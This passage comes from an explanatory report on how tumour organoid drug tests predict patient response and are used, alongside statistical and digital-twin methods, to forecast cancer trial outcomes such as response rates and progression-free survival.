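Guessing scores 0.5 on both AUROC and the C-index, but only part of the gap between the AUROC of 0.90 for shrinkage and the C-index of 0.59 for PFS reflects a real difference in how well the test predicts them. Shrinkage mostly depends on how many cancer cells the drug kills in the first weeks, which is close to what an organoid test measures. PFS also depends on regrowth, new metastases and the patient's general health, and a test lasting about a week gives little information on any of these.

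The rest of the gap comes from what the two measures compare. AUROC only compares responders with non-responders, while the C-index also compares a patient who got worse after five months with one who got worse after six. Doctors often scan patients about every eight weeks, so the recorded order of those two patients may depend on when they were scanned.

A yes-or-no prediction also limits the C-index, because it cannot rank two patients who received the same result. Analysts usually count such pairs as half right. If the hazard ratio stays at 2.82 over time, the patient with the unfavourable result gets worse first in 2.82/3.82, or 74%, of pairs with different results. If the results split the patients evenly, half of all pairs are ties, and the C-index is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62. If a quarter of patients are in one group, it falls to 0.59, the value Orakl reported.

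So a test with a C-index of 0.59 can separate two groups of patients quite well, but it is still a poor basis for telling an individual patient how long a treatment will last.

### What other groups found

Two more studies can be compared with Orakl's figures. *Pancreatic cancer patient-derived organoids capture therapy response and tumor evolution* (Gout and colleagues) matches organoid results with 94 courses of treatment in 46 patients from the team's collection in Ulm. *Functional Precision Medicine Using MicroOrganoSpheres for Treatment Response Prediction* (Gobits, Schleußner and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 37 colorectal tumours from 21 patients in tiny droplets of gel. Many of the team behind the second study work for Xilis, the company behind the droplet method.

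| Study | Cases compared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall | Correct if always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryspeert and colleagues | 56 patients | 83% | 88% | 83% to 88% | Not reported |
| Smabers and colleagues | 23 patients | 93% | 50% | 78% | 65% |
| Gout and colleagues | 94 treatments | 85% | 65% | 73% | 57% |
| Gobits and colleagues | 37 tumours | 82% | 85% | 83% | 70% |

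The last column for Gobits and colleagues is a reconstruction. Their published percentages fit 26 tumours with one outcome and 11 with the other.

In the three studies outside Orakl, the test was 13 to 16 percentage points more accurate than guessing the same outcome for every patient. That is a real improvement, but smaller than a reader might expect from the headline accuracy. The margin for Orakl is unknown because it depends on how many of the 56 patients responded.

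Sensitivity is above 80% in all four studies, while specificity ranges from 50% to 88%. The tests rarely miss a patient who will respond, but more often give a false positive, where the organoid responds to the drug and the patient's tumour does not. Smabers and colleagues suggest that organoids and patients disagree partly because tissue is missing from the dish and partly because patients process the drug differently. False positives are the more dangerous errors for a company forecasting trials, since they make a drug look better than it is.

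Orakl's specificity is the highest of the four. Its test may be better, but choosing a cut-off after seeing the patients' outcomes could also produce a high figure, and the company doesn't explain in the abstract how it chose its cut-off. Gobits and colleagues used whichever cut-off gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. They then tested it on the same tumours they had used to choose it, which makes any test look more accurate than it is. With ten responders and ten non-responders, a test with no predictive value would be right 62% of the time on average if researchers could pick the best cut-off afterwards.

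Gobits and colleagues also grew their cultures from tumours that surgeons removed after the patients' chemotherapy. The cells had already survived the drugs, so the tests were "predicting" a response that had already happened. The laboratory staff did not know the outcomes when they ran the tests, which rules out one kind of bias, but the study can't show how well a sample taken before treatment would have predicted the response. Patients with more sensitive cultures went a median of 8.4 months after surgery without the cancer returning, compared with 4.2 months for the others, but the group was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

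### What counts as a response

The studies also define response differently. In the Dutch table above, any shrinkage counted as a response, although trials usually require 30%. Gobits and colleagues counted a metastasis as responding unless it grew by 20% or more, so one that stayed the same size also counted.

Smabers and colleagues scored their organoids on a scale where lower numbers mean greater sensitivity to the drugs. In the oxaliplatin group, organoids scored 0.73 if the patient's cancer progressed, 0.45 if it was stable and 0.50 if the patient had a formal response. The test could identify tumours that would grow during treatment but could not distinguish a large shrinkage from a small one, which matters to anyone forecasting a response rate.

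Another difficulty is that metastases in the same patient may respond differently. Gobits and colleagues had two or more samples from ten patients. For seven, the test would have been right whichever sample the laboratory had used, and for one it would have been wrong with any of them. For the other two, whether the test was right depended on which tumour the sample came from.

More encouragingly, Smabers and colleagues found that results from an organoid grown from one metastasis correlated more strongly with the change in all of a patient's measured tumours combined (0.54 to 0.60) than with the change in the metastasis it came from (0.41 to 0.49). This is probably because adding several tumours together evens out errors in measuring each one.

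### Results that differ by drug

An organoid test can predict patients' response to one drug but not to another. The best-known example is a 2019 study by Ooft and others, which covered 29 cases of metastatic colorectal cancer. According to *Clinical Translation of Patient-Derived Organoids* (Yue, Carchidi and colleagues, 2026), the organoids predicted the response to irinotecan-based treatments in more than 80% of cases, but their results did not correlate with the response to 5-FU plus oxaliplatin.

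N-acetylcysteine may have caused the failure. Many laboratories add this antioxidant to the liquid that organoids grow in, and it interferes with oxaliplatin. Smabers and colleagues left it out of their oxaliplatin tests and think this is one reason their results were better. If they are right, an ingredient that does no harm in most drug tests can make the results unreliable for one drug. A company testing a new compound could miss a similar problem because it would have no patient outcomes to compare with its results.

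One way to check organoids is to test them with drugs that have a known genetic marker. In colorectal cancer, doctors give cetuximab and panitumumab, which block a growth signal, only to patients without RAS mutations, because the drugs don't work in patients who have them. The 2026 review *Colorectal cancer organoids* reports that organoids with RAS mutations were uniformly resistant to cetuximab, while 83.3% of those without them were sensitive. These results agree with the known marker, although a doctor could have learned the same from sequencing the tumour.

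It is less certain that organoids can show which of two chemotherapies will work better for the same patient. Most of the cultures that Gobits and colleagues tested were about equally sensitive to oxaliplatin-based and irinotecan-based treatment. Smabers and colleagues found that organoids resistant to one treatment were mostly resistant to others, with seven exceptions. A test could therefore predict outcomes fairly well just by identifying tumours that are hard to kill with any treatment. Such a test would help forecast how a group of patients will do on chemotherapy, but not which of two drugs will do better in a trial.

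One test would be whether a patient's outcome matches the organoid's result for the drug they received more closely than its result for a drug they did not receive. Orakl's growth modulation figures provide part of this evidence because they compare two treatments in the same person.

### How much a "sensitive" result is worth

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test performs among patients whose response to the drug is already known. A doctor or drugmaker starts with the test result and wants to know how likely the patient is to respond. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of patients who respond to the drug.

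If 1,000 patients receive a drug that works in half of them, Orakl's figures of 83% and 88% imply that 415 of the 500 who respond have organoids that test as sensitive. Organoids from 60 (12%) of the 500 who don't respond also test as sensitive. Of these 475 "sensitive" results, 415, or 87%, are right.

If the drug works in only 200 of 1,000 patients, 166 of those 200 would test as sensitive, and so would 96 of the 800 who don't respond. That makes 262 "sensitive" results, of which 166, or 63%, are right.

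| Share of patients who respond | "Sensitive" results that are right | "Resistant" results that are right | Share of organoids that test as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 84% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 63% | 95% | 26% |
| 5% | 27% | 99% | 16% |

The lab's "resistant" results are right more often when fewer patients respond to the drug. At a 5% response rate, though, predicting that nobody will respond is right 95% of the time without any lab test.

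The last column matters most for forecasting trials. Someone who only counted the sensitive organoids would expect a response rate of 16% from a drug whose true rate is 5%. Even a drug that helped nobody would appear to work in 12% of patients. Since most cancer drugs fail, forecasters will often be dealing with response rates this low, where false positives outnumber true ones. They can correct the count if they know the specificity, but Orakl measured its specificity on drugs that doctors already use, and it may be different for a new one.

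### Letting organoids choose the treatment

In all the studies above, doctors chose the treatment without using the organoids. A harder test is to give patients the drug that worked best on their organoids and see whether they do better than they otherwise would have.

*Precision medicine applied to metastatic colorectal cancer using tumor-derived organoids* (Jensen, Rogatto and colleagues, 2023) reports a phase II trial at a Danish hospital. The trial enrolled 90 people whose cancer had progressed despite the standard drugs, or who could not take them. The researchers obtained usable biopsies from 82 and grew and tested organoids from 44. Before their results arrived, three of those 44 died and seven became too ill for treatment. The other 34 started a drug chosen with the help of the test.

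Two months later, 17 of the 34 patients (50%) were alive without progression. The team had set the threshold for success beforehand at 14 of 45 (31%). Median progression-free survival was 67 days and median overall survival was 189 days. No patient's tumours shrank enough to count as a response, though Jensen and colleagues point out that responses are rare at this stage of the disease.

The trial had no control arm, so the team compared its patients with the placebo groups of two earlier trials, in which about 20% were free of progression at the first check. At that rate, about 7 of the 34 patients would have reached two months without progression, and 17 did. But some of the 34 would probably have done better than the earlier placebo groups even without a drug. Treatment began a median of 51 days after enrolment, and people with the fastest-growing cancers had died or become too ill by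 then. Of the 34 who were treated, 25 had the best possible score for general fitness.

Even if the drugs helped, the trial cannot show that testing the organoids improved the choice of drug, because a doctor picking from the same list without the test might have done as well. To find out, researchers would have to test every patient's organoids, then randomly assign half of the patients to the drug chosen using the test and half to the drug their doctor would choose without it.

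The laboratory's definition of sensitivity adds to the doubt. It compared each organoid with samples from 100 other patients, so a drug that does little for most people could count as a good choice if it worked better than usual on that organoid. All 44 tested patients received at least one drug suggestion. The most common was gemcitabine with capecitabine, and 6 of the 12 people who took it reached two months without progression.

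Of the 90 patients who enrolled, 17 (19%) received a drug chosen this way and were free of progression two months into treatment. Yue and colleagues estimate that 18% of all enrolled patients "likely benefited", but this is generous because some would have remained stable anyway.

Other trials have not settled the question. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Ooft and others, in which six colorectal cancer patients received targeted drugs chosen with organoids and none responded. Yue and colleagues describe AVATAR, a randomised phase III trial in pancreatic cancer that used organoids alongside genetic tests, and report that patients who received the matched treatment lived longer. However, patients had to survive until their results arrived to receive it, so this group would tend to live longer even if the matching were useless.

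### ORGANOTREAT

Gustave Roussy has a trial of its own, ORGANOTREAT, with Orakl's chief executive Fanny Jaulin as study director. It began in January 2022, and Université Paris-Saclay's *Cancer* reports that the team's method can produce treatment recommendations in less than two months. The trial's registry entry, which the website Syfrah (2022) reproduces, describes three parts:

- ORGANOTREAT-01 is a pilot study in advanced colorectal cancer. Its main measure is how many patients get a chemogram within ten weeks of their biopsy.
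- ORGANOTREAT-02A covers colorectal and pancreatic cancer and measures how many patients receive the treatment that a panel of experts recommends from the chemogram.
- ORGANOTREAT-02B randomly assigns patients to chemogram-guided treatment or the standard of care and compares PFS.

The third part would supply what the Danish trial lacked. Only patients with a chemogram are randomised, so both arms contain only people whose tumours grew in the laboratory and who lived long enough to get a result. Patients in the control arm can switch to chemogram-guided treatment later. This is kinder to them and doesn't affect the PFS comparison, but it will make any difference in overall survival harder to detect.

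It isn't clear whether the randomised part has started. The entry, last updated in December 2025, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, and describes the allocation of patients as non-randomised. The target is 152 participants across all three parts, and the investigators plan to analyse each type of cancer separately, so the randomised groups would be small. The last main measurements are due in January 2028. Yue and colleagues listed the trial in August 2026 without any published results.

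A good result from ORGANOTREAT-02B would be the strongest evidence so far that the method developed at Gustave Roussy can pick the best of several existing treatments for a patient. Yue and colleagues also list a larger trial of the same question in breast cancer, which is recruiting about 300 people to compare organoid-guided treatment with the doctor's choice.

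## Turning organoid results into a forecast for a clinical trial

Orakl has no tumour samples from the people in the trial it is forecasting, who may not have enrolled yet, so it uses organoids from other patients as stand-ins. European Biotechnology's *Orakl takes on four Sanofi cancer assets* outlines the method. Orakl first calculates a prognosis score, a number that sums up how a patient is likely to fare, from factors such as general fitness, tumour mutations and earlier treatment. It then combines the score with drug tests on colorectal and pancreatic organoids, matches the organoids to the people in the trial, and forecasts PFS and response rate for each arm.

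An April 2026 preprint tested the model on 23 finished trials, according to Stanciuc. Press accounts of it leave out the model's formula, the weight of each fact, and which patients and trials Orakl used to build it. Digital Watch's *Orakl Oncology aims to transform cancer drug development* reports that the data cover 40 variables per patient. Pennic adds that Orakl has detailed molecular profiles of the tumours and medical records that follow patients over time, and that it refines the model with each new experiment.

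Orakl calls the result a cohort of virtual patients. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"* reserves a similar term, "digital twin", for a computer model that keeps updating, and being updated by, the living system it represents. A virtual patient in a trial forecast doesn't represent any particular person in the trial, so Orakl's cohort is closer to what that review calls a reference panel, a set of cultures that represents a population.

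Anyone making this kind of forecast has to solve the same few problems, and statisticians have standard methods for most of them. Orakl may do some of the following steps differently.

### Making the collection resemble the trial

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests a new drug on its collection of 100 pancreatic organoids. The drug works better on tumours that have not been exposed to chemotherapy, and the planned trial will have a higher proportion of these tumours than the collection does.

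| Patients | Organoids in the collection | Organoids that respond | Share of the trial | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30 | 15 (50%) | 60% | 2 |
| Already treated | 70 | 14 (20%) | 40% | 0.57 |

Counting the organoids that respond gives a response rate of 29%. Weighting the two groups by their share of the trial's patients gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. The simple count is therefore nine points too low, even if every lab test is correct.

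The weights in the last column do the same job, and they also work when there are many groups:

Weight = group's share of the trial / group's share of the collection

Each untreated organoid has a weight of 2 and each of the others has a weight of 0.57, so the 29 responding organoids add up to 38 out of 100 (15 × 2 + 14 × 0.57).

Weighting makes the forecast less precise because 30 of the organoids count much more than the others. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100² / (30 × 2² + 70 × 0.57²), or about 70. The forecast is therefore about as precise as one from 70 organoids that matched the trial without weighting, and the 95% confidence interval for the 38% is 27% to 49%.

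For a finished trial, the forecaster can take the patients' characteristics from the published results, which usually list each characteristic separately. They might show that 60% of patients were untreated and 45% had liver metastases, but not how many were in both groups. A method called raking needs only the separate percentages. The forecaster adjusts the weights to match the first percentage, then the second, which slightly throws off the match to the first, and repeats both steps until the weights match both.

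Nobody has such a table for a trial that hasn't started, so the forecaster has to guess who will enrol. If only 40% of patients are untreated, the response rate in the example falls from 38% to 32%.

### How many characteristics to match

Matching on more characteristics makes the organoids more like the trial's patients but leaves fewer organoids to use. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into 32 types, so the 70 pancreatic organoids in Orakl's 2024 study would average about two per type. If all 40 of the study's variables were yes-or-no, there would be more than a trillion types.

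Unlearn's *Part 2: From data matching to trial-calibrated digital twins in oncology* describes a search of the company's data for patients who met all the entry criteria for BREAKWATER, a phase III trial for people with metastatic colorectal cancer and a particular BRAF mutation. About 8% to 12% of patients with the disease have the mutation, and the search found only five patients who met all the criteria. Unlearn sells a modelling alternative to matching, so it had a reason to pick a striking case. But organoid collections are much smaller than databases of patient records, so they would contain even fewer matches.

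A prognosis score avoids much of this problem because the forecaster can match on one number instead of 40. M3 India's *AI platform identifies which patients are likely to benefit most* reports on a study that supports the idea. The researchers used machine learning to group patients by risk and concluded that prognosis predicts survival and benefit from treatment better than a trial's entry criteria do.

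However, two patients can have the same score for different reasons. One may be fit but have been through several treatments, while the other is frail and untreated. The difference may not matter for a chemotherapy that works about equally well in both, but such differences matter a lot for a drug that only works against one mutation. The sensible compromise is to match patients exactly on the one or two features the drug depends on and use the score for everything else. Orakl's score includes mutations, but the press accounts don't mention whether the company also matches patients on them separately.

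### From sensitive organoids to a response rate

The 38% in the example is the share of organoids that respond, and some of those are false positives. A forecaster who knows how accurate the test is can correct for this:

Response rate = (share of organoids that respond − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. With the 83% sensitivity and 88% specificity that Orakl reported in 2024, the forecast is (38 − 12) / (83 − 12), or 37%, barely below the uncorrected 38%. With the 85% sensitivity and 65% specificity from the Ulm study of pancreatic organoids, it is (38 − 35) / (85 − 35), or 6%.

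The same lab results could therefore mean a very promising drug or a nearly useless one, depending on specificity, which researchers have measured in only a few dozen patients. This uncertainty is probably the weakest point in a response-rate forecast.

A laboratory can instead set the cut-off using published trials. It tests an approved drug on its organoid collection, chooses the cut-off at which the share of responding organoids equals the drug's response rate in patients, and applies that cut-off to similar new drugs. This draws on hundreds of trial patients instead of a few dozen with matching organoids. But the method would give the right response rate for the approved drug even if the test picked out the wrong tumours, so it is only safe when other evidence shows that the test can tell which tumours respond.

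### From lab response to progression-free survival

To forecast PFS, the forecaster has to turn a lab reading into a rate of progression. The usual tool is the Cox model, which statisticians have used for survival data since the 1970s:

Hazard = baseline hazard × exp(prognosis score + b × AUC)

The hazard is the rate at which patients get worse or die, and the baseline is that rate for a reference patient. AUC is the area under the organoid's dose-response curve, and a lower AUC means the drug killed more cells. The coefficient b measures how strongly the lab result is tied to the outcome. The forecaster estimates it from patients who have both an organoid and a known PFS. Smabers and colleagues found such a link for 5-FU and oxaliplatin, with organoid results related to both PFS and overall survival.

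In the invented example, suppose b is 3.57, so that each fall of 0.1 in the AUC cuts the hazard by 30%. The weighted average AUC is 0.60 for the standard of care and 0.50 for the new drug. The hazard ratio is then exp(3.57 × (0.50 − 0.60)), or 0.70.

The prognosis score drops out of that calculation because randomisation gives both arms the same mix of patients. A good prognosis score can make the forecast of each arm's median PFS quite accurate, but it can't help to identify the better arm. Identifying the better arm requires the organoid results or other knowledge about the drugs.

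Estimating b is difficult because it relies on comparing different patients on the same treatment, whereas the forecast compares two drugs in the same patients. Some patients with sensitive organoids do better only because their tumours are easy to treat with any drug. This makes b too large, so the forecast exaggerates the difference between the drugs.

Random error in the laboratory has the opposite effect. Suppose repeated tests correlate at about 0.65, as did the two most consistent screens that Zhu and colleagues compared. The estimated b would be about 65% of its true value, and a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.70 would get a forecast of 0.79. The two errors may partly cancel, but they would cancel exactly only by luck.

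### Reading the median from a survival curve

A drugmaker usually wants the forecast in months. If the hazard in each arm is constant, the new arm's median progression-free survival is the standard arm's median divided by the hazard ratio. For example, if the standard arm's median is four months and the hazard ratio is 0.7, the new arm's median is 4/0.7, or about 5.7 months.

The forecaster doesn't need to assume a constant hazard if they have a survival curve for the standard arm, which shows the share of patients still free of progression over time. As long as the hazard ratio stays at 0.7, the new arm's curve is the standard curve raised to the power of 0.7. The new arm therefore reaches 50% when the standard arm is at 0.5^(1/0.7), or 37%, and the forecaster can read that time off the standard curve. If the curve falls steeply and reaches 37% at five months, the forecast is 5.0 months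 instead of 5.7.

The recent RASolute 302 trial shows how much this can matter. It compared daraxonrasib, a drug that blocks the cancer-driving RAS proteins, with chemotherapy in people with metastatic pancreatic cancer who had already had one treatment. Consultant360 reports a median progression-free survival of 3.6 months on chemotherapy and a hazard ratio of 0.49. Dividing 3.6 by 0.49 gives an estimated median of 7.3 months for daraxonrasib, close to the actual median of 7.2 months.

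The same shortcut overestimates overall survival. CancerNetwork (2026) reports a median of 6.7 months on chemotherapy and a hazard ratio of 0.40. Dividing the median by the hazard ratio predicts 16.8 months on daraxonrasib, but the actual median was 13.2, possibly because the death rate rose over time as patients became sicker. When the death rate rises, a given hazard ratio adds fewer months of survival.

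### Why forecasters simulate a whole cohort

The forecaster calculates a PFS curve for each virtual patient, averages the curves and reads the median from the result. Making one forecast for a typical patient would be simpler, but it can give the wrong answer. Imagine a trial in which half of the patients have a type of cancer with a median PFS of two months and the other half have a type with a median of ten months. The average of the two medians is six months, but the median for the whole group is only 4.1 months, because by then about three quarters of the first half and a quarter of the second have got worse.

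*Combining standard chemoradiotherapy with CAR-T cell therapy in malignant gliomas* (2026) uses a similar method to model brain tumours. To reproduce a clinical trial, the researchers simulate a new cohort with the same number of patients and base their conclusions on the whole cohort. Where they don't know how a characteristic varies between people, they draw values evenly from the plausible range, a choice they say can change the predicted outcome of treatment.

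Using the same number of patients also shows how much of the result is due to chance. Even if the true median PFS is exactly 5.7 months, the median in an arm of 40 patients will typically be about a month higher or lower, so no model can forecast a trial that small more closely than that except by luck. With 250 patients, the typical gap is about 0.4 months.

### Drug combinations

Most people who have chemotherapy for colorectal or pancreatic cancer receive more than one drug at a time. The best evidence on a drug combination comes from testing that combination on organoids, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of drugs. Gustave Roussy's published method puts about 170,000 cells into drug wells to test 25 drugs one at a time, each at three doses. Those drugs make 300 pairs, and testing every pair at all nine dose combinations would take about six million cells from each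 patient.

Testing the drugs separately and calculating their combined effect is cheaper than testing every combination. If one drug leaves 60% of the cells alive, another leaves 50%, and they act independently, together they should leave 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The calculation will be wrong if one drug strengthens or weakens the other. *ScreenShot* (2026) presents a model for screening combinations that is meant to work from only a few measurements, so a laboratory might be able to test some combinations and predict the others.

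Forecasters also need to know whether the same tumours respond to both drugs. Suppose 40% of tumours respond to drug A and 30% to drug B. The share that respond to at least one of them is 70% if there is no overlap, 58% if the responses are independent, and 40% if every tumour that responds to B also responds to A. A laboratory with an organoid collection can see the overlap directly. For chemotherapy, the share is probably towards the low end, since organoids resistant to one treatment in the Dutch study were mostly resistant to others.

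Patients may also be unable to tolerate both drugs at the full doses used when each is given alone. A forecaster who assumes those doses will then overestimate the combination's benefit.

### Drugs unlike any in the training data

For a drug that works in a new way, there is no patient data from which to estimate b. The easiest solution is to use the value from chemotherapy, but this assumes that a given amount of cell death in the dish benefits a patient equally whatever caused it. If the link between cell death and benefit is half as strong for the new drug, the hazard ratio in the example is 0.84 instead of 0.70. The new arm's median is then 4.8 months instead of 5.7, so the predicted benefit is about twice the real one.

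A forecaster could instead borrow b from the most similar drugs available, or wait for phase I and adjust it using the first few dozen patients. Waiting is safer but loses part of the advantage of an early forecast. In either case, the client should get a range of forecasts for different plausible values of b, because b is the biggest source of doubt.

Orakl has already applied its model to newer drugs. One of its abstracts for the American Society of Clinical Oncology, judging by its title, compares drugs that block many forms of RAS with drugs that block only the KRAS G12D mutant, in pancreatic cancers with that mutation. Nine of the abstract's 14 authors work for Orakl, according to the society's disclosure page.

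Comparing two new drugs with each other may be easier than comparing either with chemotherapy. If both act on the same target and have the same b, a mistake in b changes the size of the forecast difference but not which drug is forecast to do better. For a drugmaker deciding whether to start a phase III trial against chemotherapy, such a mistake could change which treatment is forecast to do better. The drugmaker also has less of a track record to go on, because most of the 23 trials in Orakl's preprint involved standard chemotherapy.

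### What machine learning adds

A statistician could do everything described so far without machine learning, which becomes useful when measurements are missing. *ODFormer*, for example, is a "virtual organoid" for pancreatic cancer that predicts drug response from a tumour's mutations and gene activity, without anyone growing the tumour. A company could use a model like this to estimate drug responses for tumours that fail to grow in the lab, as long as it had sequenced the original tissue. But the model can only learn drug responses from organoids that did grow, so its predictions are least reliable for the tumours where a company would need them.

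Organoid data are also scarce. Zhu and colleagues point out that most models of drug response are trained on cancer cell lines, which differ from patients' tumours in their genes and molecules. *PharmaFormer predicts clinical drug responses through transfer learning guided by patient derived organoid* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses both kinds of data. Through transfer learning, PharmaFormer first learns general patterns from a large set of cell-line data, then adjusts to a smaller, more relevant set of organoid data.

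It is harder for such models to make predictions for new patients. *Distribution-Conditioned Transport* (2026) describes a test using organoids from ten people with colorectal cancer, under 11 treatments. Models predicted what a population of cells would look like after treatment, based on 43 proteins. For patients already in the training data, one version of the paper's new model had an error of 0.0064, against 0.0219 for an existing method called scGen. For patients not in the training data, that advantage nearly disappeared, with an error of 0.0259 against scGen's 0.0265. The second comparison is more relevant to forecasting a trial, because everyone in a future trial is a new patient.

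Orakl has less need to predict how cells will react to a drug, because it can test the drug on the organoids. Machine learning could help it more with the step from organoid to patient, but that is where it has the fewest examples. Its 2024 study had PFS data for 53 patients and used 40 variables, which is little more than one patient per variable. A common rule of thumb for survival models is to have at least ten progressions or deaths per variable, so 53 patients would support about five. A more flexible model could easily find patterns that exist only by chance. Orakl has probably collected more data since then, and it can use methods that penalise complicated models, but this shortage of patient data is why it wants to spend so much of the new money on the laboratory.

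A few well-chosen facts about each patient may be enough. *Systematic review: predictive value of organoids in colorectal cancer* describes a study by Wang and others that used organoids to predict whether patients would go a year without progression. The AUROC was 0.731 with the organoid results alone, and 0.901 after adding the tumour's location, its type under the microscope and whether the surgeon had removed all of it. Orakl could show how much its organoids add to facts like these by forecasting the same trials twice, once with the prognosis score alone and once with the lab results added.

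## Forecasting trials from patient records or early scans instead

A drugmaker can also forecast a trial without growing tumours. It can model patients from their records and tumour genes, extrapolate from a trial's first scans, or assume that patients will do about as well as those in earlier trials. Organoids are slow to grow and use up scarce tissue, so a forecast based on them is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than these alternatives or available sooner.

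### Modelling patients from records and molecular data

The London company Concr uses a system named FarrSight-Twin to make what it calls digital twins of cancer patients. The system combines molecular data on one patient's tumour with data from thousands of other patients who had various treatments, and estimates how likely that patient is to respond to a particular drug. In October 2024 Concr's researchers presented a test on eight finished trials that had each randomly assigned patients to one of two treatments. They made a twin of every participant, simulated both treatments in each trial and compared the predicted response rates with the published ones.

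The researchers knew the results of the first four trials when they simulated them but not those of the last four, according to The ASCO Post's *Scientists Develop a ‘Digital Twin’ Model to Predict Cancer Treatment Responses*. The predictions agreed with the results in all eight, but only the last four are a real test. Neither The ASCO Post nor the conference press release from EORTC (2024), a European cancer research organisation, explains how close a prediction had to be to count as agreeing. If it only had to pick the arm with the higher response rate, random guessing would get all four right one time in 16.

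EORTC also reports that 75% of patients who had received the treatment the model ranked best responded, against 53.5% of those who had received something else. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so some of the difference may come from how doctors chose which patients got which drug. Concr paid for the work, and all the drugs were established ones, such as taxanes and platinum drugs.

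Concr's later studies are about individual patients, not the results of whole trials. In an interview for *Bayesian Digital Twins Show Potential For Predicting Prognosis And Treatment Response* (Proch, 2026), co-founder Uzma Asghar described a retrospective study of 149 women with triple-negative breast cancer. When the model predicted that a standard chemotherapy would fail, it was right 91% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the women responded to the chemotherapy.

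In August 2026 the company published a fuller test, *Multi-modal digital twin model outperforms conventional biomarker stratification in pancreatic cancer* (Griffiths, Knox and colleagues, 2026). It used data from 206 people with advanced pancreatic cancer to compare how well the digital twin model and a conventional gene signature predicted whose tumours would shrink or stay stable on chemotherapy. In the 168 patients with the classical subtype, the two did about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.59. In the 38 with the more aggressive basal-like subtype, the model scored 0.72 and the gene signature 0.45.

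A score of 0.45 is worse than guessing, so the gene signature was easy to beat. The model classified 25 of the 38 basal-like patients correctly (66%), while predicting progression for every patient would have been correct for 21 (55%). The difference between the two AUROCs was also not statistically significant when the researchers compared them across the five parts of their data. Griffiths and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Cambridge Enterprise, whose venture arm has invested in Concr, was less careful and wrote that the model "consistently outperformed conventional biomarkers", although it had no clear advantage in four fifths of the patients. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, describes the study as small and its benefit as limited to one subtype and one treatment.

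Predictions from a model like this are hardest to make for a drug that no patient has taken. FarrSight's training data cover 190,005 patients, 17,633 compounds, 890 cell lines and 335 human tumours grown in mice, and the model uses the laboratory data to help predict what happens in people. For a new drug, it would have to rely on the data from cell lines and mice, which organoids are supposed to improve on.

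### Virtual control arms

Patient records are more useful for predicting how people would have done on an existing treatment. Researchers can use them to build a virtual control arm, a group of past patients who stand in for the standard-of-care arm of a trial.

*Quemliclustat and chemotherapy with or without zimberelimab in metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma* (Wainberg, Manji and colleagues, 2026) did this for a phase I trial in which every patient received the new drug quemliclustat. The researchers found 515 people in earlier trials who had received the same chemotherapy without quemliclustat and would have met the new trial's main entry criteria. For each of the 122 patients on the chosen dose, they picked one similar person from the 515. They matched exactly on whether the cancer had spread to the liver and matched the other characteristics using a propensity score, which is the estimated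 chance that someone with given characteristics would be in the new trial rather than an earlier one.

| | Quemliclustat and chemotherapy | Virtual control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 39% | 41% |
| Median PFS | 6.3 months | 5.5 months |
| Median overall survival | 15.7 months | 9.8 months |

Only the difference in overall survival was statistically significant. Quemliclustat might prolong life without shrinking more tumours, since it works by reducing suppression of the immune system. But the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed, such as the treatments they received after the trial. Arcus Biosciences' *Study of Quemliclustat and Chemotherapy Versus Placebo and Chemotherapy* describes a phase III trial with a real control arm, which should show whether the drug prolongs life.

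*Strategic roadmap for delivery of clinical trials* warns that differences in patients, in how doctors measure outcomes and in follow-up schedules can all bias such comparisons. The schedule alone can affect PFS, because doctors usually discover progression at the next scan, on average half an interval after it happens. If one trial scans patients every 8 weeks and another every 12, the second will record progression about two weeks later for the same disease. That is more than half of the 0.8-month difference in PFS in the table.

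Researchers can check a virtual arm by comparing it with a real trial arm that received the same treatment. *Constructing an External Control Arm Using the French REALYSA Cohort* compared 191 people with advanced Hodgkin lymphoma from a French patient cohort with 410 in a trial arm. After two years, 88.8% of the cohort and 89.1% of the trial patients were alive without progression. The two rates are close, but few patients in either group progressed or died, so the hazard ratio of 0.89 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.55 to 1.47.

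### Extrapolating from the first scans

Once a trial has begun, data from its own patients predict its result better than data from past patients. The trial patients' tumours start to shrink or grow months before enough patients have progressed or died to give a result. *PIONEER* (Naguib, Berché and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that forecasts the final result from early measurements of tumour size.

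The model needs the combined diameter of each patient's main tumours at every scan, a few facts such as age, general fitness and blood results, and the dates of any progression, death or dropout. It also needs the same data from an earlier trial in the same disease. It treats each patient's tumours as a part that shrinks under treatment and a part that keeps growing:

Size = p × exp(−d × t) + (1 − p) × exp(g × t)

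Size is relative to the start of treatment, t is the time in weeks, p is the share that shrinks, and d and g are the rates of shrinkage and growth. The full model also lets growth slow over time, because otherwise the tumours would grow without limit.

Two invented patients show why early scans can mislead:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that shrinks (p) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Shrinkage rate per week (d) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
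| Growth rate per week (g) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Size at week 6 | 68% | 67% |
| Size at week 12 | 53% | 53% |
| Week of progression | 33 | 26 |

Progression here means the tumours have grown to 20% above their smallest size. After two scans the patients look the same, but B's cancer progresses seven weeks sooner. To handle this, the model assumes that patients' rates vary around a group average, which it estimates from both trials. The fewer scans a patient has, the closer their estimated rates stay to that average.

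PFS depends on whether patients develop new tumours or die, as well as on the size of their main tumours, so the model has separate hazards for new tumours, death and dropping out. Some of these hazards depend on tumour size, and the model estimates the sizes and hazards together. It then generates 2,000 sets of plausible values and, for each one, simulates what will happen to every patient who has not yet progressed or died. The results give a range of forecasts for PFS, overall survival and response rate.

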